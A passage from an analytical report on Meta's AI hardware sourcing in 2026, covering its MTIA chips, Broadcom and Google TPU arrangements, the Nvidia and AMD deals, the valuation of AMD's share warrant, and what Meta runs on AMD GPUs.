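| MTIA 400 | Generative AI, with ranking and recommendation | 1.5 | Laboratory tests finished; deployment in preparation |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | 3 | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 4.5 | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

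The increase in memory bandwidth reflects the move from ranking to language models. Meta said that the last three chips could handle all its workloads, but that it would use them mainly for generative AI inference into 2027.

On 14 April Meta and Broadcom expanded their partnership to develop several more generations of MTIA. Broadcom will help design the chips, their packaging and the networks that connect them. The initial commitment is for more than 1 gigawatt, with several gigawatts to follow, according to Meta (2026). Because the deal was so large, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, would leave Meta's board, where he had served for two years, and become an adviser on its chips.

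The one-gigawatt Broadcom commitment would greatly enlarge the MTIA fleet. If Meta had 500,000 of the 90-watt chips, they would need about 113 megawatts, or about a ninth of that commitment, using Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 on chip power. By the same method, a gigawatt would power roughly 330,000 MTIA 400 chips, which use up to 1,200 watts each.

In-house chips make Meta less dependent on Nvidia and give it control of the design, which it can fit to its own models. Meta still needs Broadcom to help develop the chips and TSMC to make them.

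The March plan also complicates Zuckerberg's explanation for the AMD deal, which was that Meta wanted AMD's GPUs for "efficient inference compute". Fifteen days later, Meta argued that mainstream chips are usually built for the most demanding training and are often less cost-effective for inference, and that it had designed its own MTIA 450 and 500 chips for inference first. If Meta is right, MTIA chips should eventually do much of the work that Meta bought AMD's chips to do.

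Timing probably explains most of the overlap. AMD was due to start delivering in the second half of 2026, while MTIA 450 was not due in large numbers until 2027. Meta also had reason to doubt its own schedule. In February the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported "technical challenges" with Meta's new chips, and SiliconANGLE took the Nvidia deal as a sign that the chips might be late. Meta's March announcement only partly addressed these doubts. It showed progress with ranking and inference, but Meta still described training generative models on MTIA as future work. A week earlier, Li had said that Meta planned to develop processors that could train its AI models.

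AMD's GPUs therefore protect Meta against problems with MTIA as well as with Nvidia. The terms suit that purpose because Meta has committed to only one of the 6 gigawatts in the AMD deal. If MTIA 450 and 500 arrive on time and work well, Meta may need less of the rest.

### Google's TPUs

Google designed its TPUs for its own AI and long offered them to others only through its cloud service. In November 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was considering using them, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than 4%. When Meta announced the AMD deal three months later, Reuters reported that Meta had been in talks with Google, but neither Meta nor Google had announced an agreement.

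In mid-2025, Google started a project called TorchTPU with the Meta team that works on PyTorch, the software in which most developers write AI models. Its purpose was to let PyTorch models run directly on TPUs (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). That would make it easier for Meta to use TPUs, but it also helps Google sell them to everyone else who uses PyTorch, so the project alone did not prove that Meta planned to buy any.

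That proof came in October 2026, when Google announced on its developer blog that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta. The models run through a new version of SGLang, a program that groups users' requests into batches and sends them to the chips, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* in Tom's Hardware. In November, Shan and colleagues listed Meta among Google's TPU customers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle.

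"In production" means real users depend on the results. It could describe one small service or a large part of Meta AI, and Google did not say which in its announcement. But the work is inference, so by late 2026 Meta was using TPUs for the same broad purpose Zuckerberg had given for AMD's chips.

The tests by Shan and colleagues suggest that TPUs could take on more of this work. The TPU's output per dollar was competitive even on Muse Spark Open, an open Meta model designed to run well on GPUs. Specialists at RadixArk, the company behind SGLang, prepared that result, so an ordinary customer might do less well.

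Google competes with Meta in advertising and AI, and it needs TPUs for its own models. In a severe shortage, it might keep more of them for itself, whereas Nvidia and AMD make their money by selling chips. This gives Meta a reason to use TPUs alongside AMD's GPUs rather than in place of them.

### Why Meta signed with Nvidia and AMD a week apart

Meta's purchase of millions of Nvidia chips earlier in February is consistent with diversifying. A company can diversify by buying less from its main supplier, or by adding suppliers while buying more from all of them. If the company is growing fast enough, the second approach can still reduce the main supplier's share.

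Suppose a company has 3 gigawatts of chips, of which 2.7 come from Nvidia. It then grows to 10 gigawatts, of which 6 come from Nvidia. Its Nvidia chips have more than doubled, but Nvidia's share has fallen from 90% to 60%. The share falls whenever the company's total capacity grows faster than its Nvidia capacity. (These figures are invented, since Meta does not publish its own.)

Meta is growing fast enough to buy from several suppliers. In January 2026 it told investors it could spend up to $135 billion that year, and by April it was planning for 31 data centres, 27 of them in the United States, according to TechSpot. Two sites then under construction, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana, have planned capacities of 1 and 5 gigawatts. All 6 gigawatts of AMD chips would roughly fill those two sites, leaving the others for Nvidia, MTIA and Google chips.

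| Supplier | Initial or firm quantity | Longer-term plan | In use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 2.8 GW (implied by "millions" of GPUs; terms undisclosed) | Several generations of chips | GPUs, as for years before |
| AMD | 1 GW | Up to 6 GW | Older GPUs and the first Helios racks |
| Broadcom, for MTIA | More than 1 GW | Several gigawatts | Hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mostly for ranking |
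| Google | Not known | Not known | TPUs for inference |

The two February deals also cover different periods. Nvidia was already selling Blackwell GPUs, while AMD's MI450 was months away and its Helios rack was new. A buyer that needed computing in early 2026 could not wait for AMD, but it had good reason not to rely on Nvidia alone when planning for 2030.

This shows that the deals are consistent, but not that Meta's dependence on Nvidia has fallen. If Nvidia's deliveries grow as fast as other suppliers', its share of Meta's supply will stay the same however many suppliers Meta adds. Meta also expanded its Nvidia partnership again in October 2026. Even if Nvidia's share never changes, a second GPU supplier strengthens Meta's position when it negotiates prices.

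### What it costs to run several kinds of chip

The main drawback of using several suppliers is the extra engineering work. Developers write a model in PyTorch, and a compiler must translate it into instructions for each type of chip. The most heavily used operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, need small programs called kernels, which engineers tune to the chip's memory and processors. Other software moves data between chips, divides the work among them and finds faults.

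For MTIA, Meta had to write or adapt all of this, including its own communication library, driver, debugger and monitoring tools. Meta says developers can now run the same production models on GPUs and MTIA without rewriting them. That removes much of the work for model developers, but other Meta engineers still have to maintain the underlying software.

TPUs have needed similar work. Google's first software for running PyTorch on them, released in 2020, required developers to change their code and was slow to compile. The makers of SGLang wrote a separate TPU version of their program in JAX, Google's own AI framework. According to SemiAnalysis' *SGLang-JAX*, this gave them direct access to mature TPU software, but they had to maintain a second codebase that diverged from the original.

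TorchTPU is meant to end that duplication. Its developers added support for about 450 basic operations and checked that 5,000 popular models would run on it. In simple cases a developer only has to replace the word "cuda", which refers to Nvidia's software, with "tpu". But Simpson acknowledges that this alone won't give the best speed, because developers usually size a model's parts and divide it among chips with GPUs in mind. The kernels also remain specific to TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

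Meta has to keep tuning because it releases new models every few months. With four kinds of chip, it may have to tune an important model up to four times. Meta has built AI agents that write kernels, which should reduce this work. It can also limit the work by running each model on only one or two kinds of chip. But then it could not easily move a model if one supplier were late, and it would lose some of the resilience it wanted from the portfolio.

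Much of the engineering cost is the same whether Meta buys ten thousand chips or a million, so it matters less for large orders. Suppose supporting another kind of chip takes 500 engineers at $1 million each, or $500 million a year. The Next Platform's estimate for the full AMD order averages $23.1 billion a year, so the engineers would add about 2%. They would add 50% to an order of $1 billion a year. This is one reason why buying from several suppliers suits a company of Meta's size and would make little sense for most others. It also gives Meta a reason to place a large order with any new supplier it decides to use.

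Dividing purchases among suppliers makes each order smaller, and chip companies tend to give their largest customers better prices, earlier deliveries and more influence over designs. Meta seems to have lost little of that influence. AMD is customising a GPU for it, Broadcom is designing chips with it, and Nvidia made it the first customer to use Grace alone. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta pays more per chip than it would if it bought everything from Nvidia.

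Specialised chips can also end up underused. Designers have to guess which models a chip will run, and Meta notes that the chip often reaches production two years later, when those models may have changed substantially. Meta tries to reduce this risk by releasing new versions more often and by using the same racks and networks for MTIA 400, 450 and 500. GPUs are less likely to be underused because Meta can move them to other work or rent them out, whereas it uses MTIA only internally.

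Buildings add to the expense because racks differ in power supply, cooling and networking. Changing chips can mean changing the building too, as Meta's redesign of its data centres after 2022 showed. Meta has tried to limit this cost in advance. MTIA 400 can use a form of liquid cooling that works in older data centres, and AMD's Helios follows an open rack design that Meta helped to develop.

Adding more AMD GPUs probably costs Meta less than adding TPUs did, because Meta had already installed hundreds of megawatts of AMD's earlier GPUs and had the software and staff to run them. In January 2026 Meta told investors that it had extended Andromeda, which picks a few thousand candidate advertisements from tens of millions, to run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. Together with changes to the models, this nearly tripled Andromeda's computing efficiency, according to Rijo. Meta did not separate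 the two causes, so the extra chips could account for anywhere from a little to most of the gain.

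## The view that the deal was about price

Outside commentators have suggested two ways price could have drawn Meta to AMD. Meta may have wanted a credible second supplier so that it could negotiate better prices on Nvidia's chips. Or AMD may have won the order by giving Meta a large discount in AMD shares. The share offer is easier to assess because AMD has published its main terms, while Meta and Nvidia did not disclose the terms of their February deal.

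### Pressing Nvidia for better terms

A customer with only one possible supplier cannot threaten to buy elsewhere. Once the customer has a real alternative, the supplier has a reason to lower its price or offer something else of value, such as earlier deliveries.

The Decoder's *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta* made this argument in February 2026 and gave OpenAI as a precedent. OpenAI had reportedly negotiated 30% lower prices for Nvidia GPUs just by having the option of a deal for Google's TPUs.

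The 30% figure comes from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis newsletter published that November. It estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia hardware before installing a single TPU. The estimate came from SemiAnalysis's own model of what AI hardware costs to own, not from a price that either company had announced. *TPUv7* also argued that Nvidia defends its position at the leading AI companies by "offering equity investment rather than cutting prices", since lower prices would reduce its profit margins and alarm its investors. The 30% therefore probably counts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a saving on chips.

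The claim changed as The Decoder repeated it. In its report on the newsletter, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had negotiated a discount of roughly 30% on its Nvidia fleet. By February 2026, it was describing this as 30% lower GPU prices.

An investment differs from a price cut because the buyer gives up shares in return for the money. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, and the chipmaker buys $3 billion of the company's new shares. The company spends a net $7 billion in cash, but if the chipmaker paid a fair price, the company has also given up shares worth $3 billion. It has gained only if the chipmaker overpaid or if raising the money elsewhere would have been difficult. That could easily be true of a start-up that is losing money, but it was much less likely to be true of Meta in February 2026, so OpenAI's 30% is a poor guide to what Meta could have got.

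The Decoder did not report that Meta itself had received a discount from Nvidia. The terms of the February pact are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included one. Analysts valued the pact at tens of billions of dollars, so even a small discount would have been worth having. For example, 5% off $50 billion would save $2.5 billion.

Meta may not have had much leverage over Nvidia, because chips were scarce. Lisa Su told investors on AMD's call that the supply chain was tight. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to someone else, losing part of one customer's order costs it little in the short run. The long-run risk to Nvidia is greater, because every Meta engineer who learns to work with AMD's chips makes it easier for Meta to switch away from Nvidia later.

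### The week between the two deals

Meta could have used AMD as leverage over Nvidia even though it signed with Nvidia a week before it signed with AMD, because it had already been talking to AMD for months. When an analyst asked Su whether the financial targets she had set in November 2025 included the Meta deal, she said that they did not specifically include it, and that it was "still very, very much in the works". Reports that Meta might use Google's TPUs also date from November. Nvidia therefore had good reason to think that Meta had alternatives when the two companies settled their terms.

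The dates fit equally well if Meta had no interest in leverage. It may have needed more chips than one company could supply, and signed each agreement when it was ready. The pressure may also have been on AMD. Meta had millions of Nvidia GPUs on order, so it could have turned AMD down, and that may have helped it get the shares.

Leverage alone does not explain why Meta ordered so much from AMD. If Patel and colleagues are right, OpenAI benefited from the threat of using TPUs without having installed any. Meta could have made the same kind of threat with AMD chips, but it placed a firm order for a gigawatt of them, worth roughly $10 billion to $20 billion. A firm order makes the threat more believable, including in future negotiations with Nvidia. But it is an expensive way to gain leverage unless Meta also wanted the chips or was getting them cheaply.

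### How the warrant works

Tom's Hardware described the share offer bluntly, writing that AMD was "rewarding Meta with shares" for buying its GPUs. The reward takes the form of the warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to AMD's securities filing, Meta can receive the shares only if several conditions hold:

- **Purchases:** the shares vest, or become Meta's to claim, in batches called tranches. The first vests when AMD has shipped the initial gigawatt of GPUs, and the last requires Meta to have bought all 6 gigawatts. Chips that another company buys also count if they are solely for Meta's benefit.
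- **AMD's share price:** AMD's shares must reach a series of rising thresholds, ending at $600 for the final tranche.
- **Other conditions:** Meta must meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can use the shares that have vested.
- **Time:** the warrant expires on 23 February 2031. Any shares that have not vested by then, or that Meta cannot yet claim, are lost. They are also lost if AMD ends the purchase agreement early because of a breach or other cause.

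AMD blacked out the detailed schedules in the public version, so outsiders do not know how many shares are in each tranche, what the lower price thresholds are, or how long the share price must stay above them.

At one cent each, all 160 million shares would cost Meta $1.6 million. Meta can give up a few of the shares instead of paying cash. If the shares were trading at $600, it would give up about 2,700 of them.

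Until Meta exercises the warrant, it has no vote at AMD, receives no dividends, and cannot transfer the warrant to an outside company without AMD's consent. Once it has the shares, it can sell them, within some limits. The warrant could therefore give Meta either a long-term stake in a supplier or cash to spend on chips.

A tax clause supports the view that the warrant is a discount. For US income tax, the two companies agreed to treat it as "a sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the products Meta buys, and not as payment for services, which might have given Meta taxable income as soon as it received the shares. The clause is strong evidence of how the warrant works financially but weaker evidence of why Meta signed, since the companies had tax reasons to choose that description.

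### What the warrant is worth

AMD's shares were trading just below $200 when the companies announced the deal, according to Tom's Hardware. On the morning of 4 December 2026 they were at $448.31, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). The table values all 160 million shares at three prices and divides each total by 6 gigawatts. The last column compares the value per gigawatt with The Next Platform's estimate that the GPUs will cost $19.25 billion per gigawatt.

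| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Per gigawatt | Share of GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $196.60 (about the price at signing) | $31.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 27% |
| $448.31 (4 December 2026) | $71.7 billion | $12.0 billion | 62% |
| $600 (final threshold) | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion | 83% |

At the signing price, the rebate is about $9,500, or 27%, on a GPU that The Next Platform assumed would cost $35,000. The rebate percentages depend heavily on that assumption. If a gigawatt of GPUs costs $15 billion, the lower end of Wolfe Research's range, the rebate at signing rises to 35%.

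The first row shows the most the warrant could have been worth in February, because a right to receive a share later, if certain conditions are met, cannot be worth more today than the share itself. The $96 billion in the last row is what Meta would receive if it bought all 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price tripled. AMD did not offer Meta an 83% discount in February, and Meta could not have counted on getting one.

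The conditions reduce the value below that ceiling, and a standard option-pricing formula gives a rough idea of how much the price thresholds matter. It values the right to one share at a future date, provided that the share price is then above a threshold:

value today = S × N(d), where d = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

S is the share price today, K the threshold, r the interest rate, σ the yearly volatility of the shares and T the number of years. N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns d into a number between 0 and 1. With S at $196.60, K at $600, interest of 4%, volatility of 50% and five years to run, d is −0.26 and N(d) is 0.40. Each share in the final tranche would then have been worth about $78 in February, or 40% of the price of an ordinary share. The value is this high even though the share price would have to triple, because Meta receives the share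 only if it has become very valuable.

The other tranches have lower thresholds, so their shares should be worth more than $78 each. Assuming Meta buys all the GPUs, the warrant was therefore worth between $12.5 billion and $31.5 billion at signing, or 11% to 27% of the GPUs' estimated cost. The technical and commercial conditions would lower these figures by an unknown amount, and the lower figure also depends on the assumed volatility.

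A rebate of 11% to 27% on the cost of a GPU raises the number of tokens it produces per dollar of GPU cost by 12% to 37%. AMD claims that its Helios racks produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's, so the warrant could be worth as much to Meta as the chips' claimed efficiency advantage at inference.

The value of the shares has also swung widely since the deal. AMD's stock reached a record of about $658.52 on 6 October and fell as low as $370.40 in November, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026). At those prices the 160 million shares would be worth $105 billion and $59 billion. The October record was above the $600 threshold, but whether a brief rise is enough to meet it depends on the schedule that AMD blacked out.

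No AMD shares had vested by 26 September. AMD still recorded a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion that quarter for its warrants to Meta and OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, gave the exact amount as $1,097 million and reported that AMD recorded it because deliveries were starting. The charge is less than 1% of the $155 billion that the shares in both warrants were worth in early November, probably because nearly all the purchases are still to come. It is a poor guide to the size of the discount.

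The warrant also gives Meta a reason to keep buying after the first gigawatt, because Meta loses the remaining shares if it stops. If the tranches are equal, each extra gigawatt would bring Meta 26.7 million shares, worth $12 billion at the December price.

### What analysts asked AMD

On AMD's call about the deal, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Su where the economic benefit was. He said AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock in return for about $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, which looked like "an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity "if the product is so good", and whether every MI450 customer would now want the same.

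If Arya's figures are right, AMD was giving nearly all of its profit on the order to Meta, so Meta was paying roughly what the chips cost AMD to make and sell. His profit estimate is 26% to 30% of The Next Platform's $115.5 billion, close to the 27% rebate in the table.

Su answered that the deal was "very accretive", meaning it would raise AMD's earnings per share. She said investors should look beyond the immediate economics, because working closely with Meta would improve AMD's later products and its software. She added that AMD's shareholders would benefit if Meta bought the full amount and the share price passed the thresholds. She didn't expect every customer to get such terms, because few would buy on this scale.

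The point about earnings is only a partial answer. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, had told investors the deal would increase "non-GAAP" earnings per share, an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. International Business Times reported that AMD's adjusted third-quarter earnings of $2.09 per share excluded the $1.1 billion warrant charge.

Su's argument about software is better. She told another analyst that more than 95% of the software work for Meta's custom chip would help other customers. If so, AMD is paying Meta partly to find faults and improve software that AMD can then offer to everyone. That would explain why AMD gave shares to its earliest large customers even if its chips were good. Switching from Nvidia's software also costs a buyer money, and the shares may compensate for that.

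Investors seemed to agree with Su at first. AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares, so a 9% rise was worth about $29 billion to existing shareholders, even after investors had allowed for the new shares. This was only a first reaction, but it does not suggest that investors saw the deal as an even swap.

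Timothy Arcuri of UBS said the Meta deal sounded exactly like AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, down to the share prices. He asked whether Meta would have signed without the warrant, or had seen OpenAI's terms and asked for the same. Su said AMD had not set out to repeat the OpenAI deal. She thought the MI450 would have done well without the agreement, but that 6 gigawatts over five years was "transformational". She did not say whether Meta would have bought that much without the shares.

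Meta's and OpenAI's terms are very close. In its filing for the quarter to 27 June, AMD (2026) described two warrants, each for 160 million shares at one cent a share. OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030, about four months before Meta's, and has an extra condition based on the performance of AMD's stock. Meta's terms may therefore be slightly easier. If both companies used their warrants in full, together they would own about 16% of AMD.

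The similarity suggests that OpenAI's deal set a price for very large orders, and that Meta knew what it could ask for. It does not show that Meta would have refused to buy without the shares, because even a buyer that badly wanted the chips would have asked for terms a rival had just received.

So far, Su seems to have been right that other customers would not all get warrants. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) named Anthropic, Microsoft, Oracle and several others among the companies deploying Helios, but in its filing for that quarter it described warrants only for OpenAI and Meta. AMD may be helping some of the others in different ways. According to the same filing, it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data centre rent for business partners and, after the quarter ended, had agreed to invest up to $5 billion, subject to certain conditions.

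### Circular financing

Some critics see deals like this as circular financing, in which a supplier puts money into a customer that spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, its shares rise, and it can afford to invest in more customers. Some of the demand may exist only because the supplier is paying for it, and the losses could spread if the customer fails.

Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that sceptics were accusing Nvidia of propping up AI start-ups that were losing money. They thought the charge was misplaced and that Nvidia was more likely using its investments in place of price cuts.

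In AMD's deals with Meta and OpenAI, the customer may take a stake in the supplier. ABI Research pointed out that this is the reverse of Nvidia's deals, in which Nvidia takes a stake in its customers. AMD gives Meta no cash to buy chips, and Meta gets no shares until AMD has shipped a full gigawatt. The arrangement is still circular, because a large order from Meta can raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrant more valuable, and Meta could eventually sell the shares to buy more chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

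In October 2026 chip suppliers also pledged to invest in Meta, which was preparing to sell up to $95 billion of new shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Nvidia pledged to buy $3 billion of the shares and AMD $1 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*. Broadcom apparently pledged another $1 billion. Nvidia's purchase was part of a wider agreement under which Meta will use more Nvidia processors and networking equipment, and Nvidia will help make Meta's Muse models cheaper to run. Dina reported that Su linked AMD's investment to Helios now running at Meta.

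The best reply to the charge of circularity is that these sums are small compared with Meta's spending. The $4 billion from Nvidia and AMD would cover about 11 days of spending at the top of Meta's forecast for 2026, $135 billion. The three chipmakers together would provide about 5% of the share sale if Meta sells all $95 billion. Meta also has billions of users and a large advertising business, so its demand for computing does not depend on its suppliers' money. If the chipmakers pay the same price as other investors, they receive shares worth what they paid, and Meta gets no discount.

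A critic could answer that a company selling up to $95 billion of shares does need outside money, and that the pledges helped by showing other investors that Meta's suppliers had confidence in it. Nvidia's $3 billion pledge also fits the idea that it prefers investing in customers to cutting prices. But AMD and apparently Broadcom invested as well, so the pledges are weak evidence that Meta was playing Nvidia off against AMD.

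Meta's spending is a better reply to the charge of circularity than to the view that price decided the deal. If Meta was going to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips anyway, AMD's shares did not create the demand, but they could still have determined which company got the order.

### What would show that price decided it

Meta had installed hundreds of megawatts of AMD GPUs before AMD issued the warrant, so the shares cannot explain why it started using AMD. This is evidence against the strongest version of the price argument, but the shares could still explain why Meta planned to expand to 6 gigawatts.

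Records of the negotiations would be the best evidence of whether price decided the deal. Harsh Kumar, an analyst at Piper Sandler, asked Su whether Meta had run a "bake off" between AMD and other companies, or had approached AMD with an idea for a custom chip. Su described a close collaboration that began with Meta's workloads, but did not say whether others had competed for the order. Price probably decided the matter if Meta had a more expensive rival offer that suited its workloads equally well, but not if it chose AMD over a cheaper offer.

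Comparing the terms Nvidia offered Meta before and after Nvidia learned of the talks with AMD would help test the leverage argument. A lower price afterwards would be good evidence, especially if customers of a similar size did not get it. Earlier deliveries would also be good evidence, although their value would be harder to measure.

Outsiders may learn more from Meta's decision about the second gigawatt. If Meta orders it while AMD's shares are far below the next threshold, the shares are unlikely to be its main reason for buying, though it might still hope they will recover before 2031. If Meta delays the order until the share price rises, or first asks AMD to lower the thresholds, that would suggest it is buying largely for the rebate. Outsiders would need the thresholds that AMD blacked out to apply this test properly.

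## What Meta uses AMD chips for

Meta's use of its AMD chips is better evidence of whether it bought them for inference than the companies' statements when they signed the deal. Meta has run trained models on AMD GPUs since 2024, including the language models behind its assistant. By 2026 it was also training recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD GPUs. The recent evidence is mostly about feeds, advertisements and training, and neither company has said plainly that AMD's GPUs run Muse.

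### What the companies said in February

Zuckerberg mentioned only inference, but the joint release that quoted him covered both developing and deploying models. In its own announcement, Meta did not say which workloads would run on AMD chips. It referred to "the growing demands of our AI workloads" and to having "diverse partners to support different workloads".

Lisa Su said on AMD's investor call that the design of Meta's custom GPU had started from Meta's future needs and its "highest volume workloads". In February 2026 those workloads were almost certainly ranking and recommendation, which run whenever somebody opens Facebook or Instagram. Muse did not yet exist as a product, and even in October about 1,500 times as many people used Meta's apps each day as used Muse. But Su was also talking about future needs, and Meta expected agents to grow, so she may have meant them too.

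Some analysts thought the deal was about agents. Futurum Group's *Will Meta’s Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* (2026) described the deal as putting inference first. That is a reasonable reading of Zuckerberg's comment, but it isn't evidence of what Meta runs on the chips.

He mentioned inference and personal superintelligence in the same sentence, but did not say that all the inference would be for personal superintelligence.

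### Three generations of GPUs

| GPU | Known use at Meta | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Inference, including for Llama language models | In production since 2024 |
| MI350X | Training recommendation models, other ranking and recommendation work, some training of language models | In production |
| MI450 generation, in Helios racks | Tests of Meta's workloads | First racks installed |

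AMD (2025) wrote in June 2025 that its MI300X GPU was "broadly deployed for Llama 3 and Llama 4 inference" at Meta. The Meta AI assistant used Llama, Meta's earlier family of language models, and this statement is the best evidence that AMD's GPUs have served the assistant. Because Meta has since moved to its Muse models, the statement shows that AMD's chips could do this work at scale, but not that they still do.

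In October 2026, engineers from Meta and AMD published a much fuller account, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). They reported that Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, and cited this as evidence that companies use AMD's chips largely for inference. They also wrote that models compatible with AMD GPUs make up over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. Meta could run those models on AMD chips, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the work AMD chips do.

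The MI350X was the first AMD GPU that Meta used for training on a production scale. Training came later because it is harder than running a finished model. Many GPUs have to stay synchronized, which strains the network. Engineers also run far too many training trials to tune each one for the chip, as they can with a finished model.

Meta now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs, meaning fewer than 100,000. If "hundreds of thousands" covers the whole AMD fleet, Meta has at least 200,000 AMD GPUs and uses less than half of them, possibly much less, to train recommendation models. This training's share of the computing could be larger than its share of the GPUs, since the MI350X is faster than the MI300X. Meta has also trained language models on much smaller clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs.

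Zhang and colleagues found that the MI350X trained a representative set of Meta's recommendation models about as fast as Nvidia's B200, averaging 101% of the B200's throughput. But Meta limited the MI350X to 1,000 watts and the B200 to 750, down from the usual 1,000, so that it could cool the B200 with air. If both chips drew power up to their limits, the MI350X did about 24% less work per watt.

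That result comes from training on an older chip, so it provides little evidence about the MI450's efficiency at inference. It does suggest that Meta did not choose the MI350X to save electricity. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Meta uses a mixed fleet to lower costs and depend less on one vendor, but they did not publish what either chip cost.

AMD's 2026 statements also describe a move from inference to training. In July, AMD (2026) wrote that the MI300X had given both companies experience with "production workloads", and that the MI350 series had extended the partnership into training, including for ranking and recommendation models. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), Meta's Santosh Janardhan said at AMD's July event that Meta was using MI350 GPUs in production for ranking and recommendation, and would deploy the MI450 "across the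 board".

Dina reported that AMD said in a 27 October release about the partnership that Meta used Instinct GPUs in production for training and for ranking and recommendation. The list did not include running language models, but it may be incomplete. A Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*, ends the list with a word that often means "and so on".

The same release did connect AMD with Muse, but through AMD's central processors. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) described EPYC processors as supporting "dedicated computing" environments, and 杨 specified that these environments were for Muse. They are probably the virtual machines that Muse gives each user. AMD did not claim that its GPUs ran Muse's language model. It would have had a strong commercial reason to say so if they did, although Meta may have wanted to keep it private.

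Two other statements from October suggest that Meta uses AMD chips for its assistants, but they are weak evidence. AMD said its GPUs supported Meta's Muse Spark Open model on the day Meta released it, which shows only that the model can run on AMD hardware. Dina reported that Zuckerberg called AMD a key partner in building "the compute that's running our frontier models". This is the closest either company has come to saying that AMD's GPUs run Meta's newest language models, but the comment would also be true if AMD had supplied only the central processors.

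### How AMD customised the MI450

AMD builds its large GPUs from chiplets, small chips that it joins in one package. Some do the arithmetic and others handle connections, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside them. AMD can make a different GPU by changing the number or mix of these parts, without designing a new one from scratch.

Su told investors that AMD had used this method for Meta. AMD's Jean Hu said the custom GPU needed no additional tape-out, the step of sending a finished chip layout to the factory. She called the GPU "just another variant of MI450" and said it added very little development cost.

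Meta's version of the MI450 is still a programmable GPU. AMD can change how much arithmetic, memory and networking capacity it has, but it uses the same parts as the standard MI450, which limits how specialised it can be. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, distinguished it from a full ASIC, a chip designed for a narrow set of tasks, which she said usually takes much longer to develop.

In October, Meta had yet to deploy the custom GPU, according to Dina. The first Helios racks were already running tests at Meta, so some of them may contain standard GPUs.

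### The report that Meta's version has 144 GB of memory

*Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 22 July 2026) reported that Meta's version of the chip would have 144 GB of memory, a third of the standard 432 GB, and would be optimised for recommendation systems. If so, Meta gave up the large memory that was AMD's main advantage for running language models.

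The claim comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, wrote that the custom GPU has half the standard chip's arithmetic silicon and half its memory stacks, and that each stack is shorter. The 144 GB follows from these details:

- **Standard GPU:** 12 stacks × 12 layers × 3 GB per layer = 432 GB
- **Custom GPU:** 6 stacks × 8 layers × 3 GB per layer = 144 GB

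According to Ma and colleagues, the teams that run Meta's recommendation infrastructure chose this design before the company formed TBD Lab, the group that builds its most advanced language models. They wrote that TBD Lab had no interest in the chip and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

Shilov's article repeats the SemiAnalysis claim, so the two are not independent evidence. Ma and colleagues did not name their sources for the design. They also openly campaigned against it in their article, calling it "disasterous" [sic] and urging AMD to persuade Meta to take the standard chip. They described the custom chip as settled in one place, but elsewhere wrote of what would happen "if the half MI450 design is chosen".

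The details AMD has confirmed are compatible with the claim. AMD could probably leave out half the chiplets and memory stacks without a new tape-out. Meta had also bought a modified system before. Nvidia's standard GB200 system has two GPUs per CPU, but Meta bought a version with one, called Ariel, because its recommendation systems needed more CPU processing. Ma and colleagues calculated that Ariel cost 14% more to own and run than the standard system, and wrote that the language-model teams did not use the extra CPUs and memory. Meta bought the standard configuration in the next generation.

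The 144 GB claim is unconfirmed, but the Ariel episode makes it more plausible as an account of what Meta planned. The episode also shows that Meta is willing to go back to a standard design. AMD was still describing a custom GPU in October, so the companies had not abandoned customisation, but they could have changed the amount of memory.

### How recommendation models use memory

A recommendation model predicts whether a particular person will watch a video, click on an advertisement or respond to a post. It usually has two parts. The sparse part consists of enormous tables, called embedding tables, which hold numbers representing users, posts and advertisements. The dense part combines these numbers to calculate the prediction.

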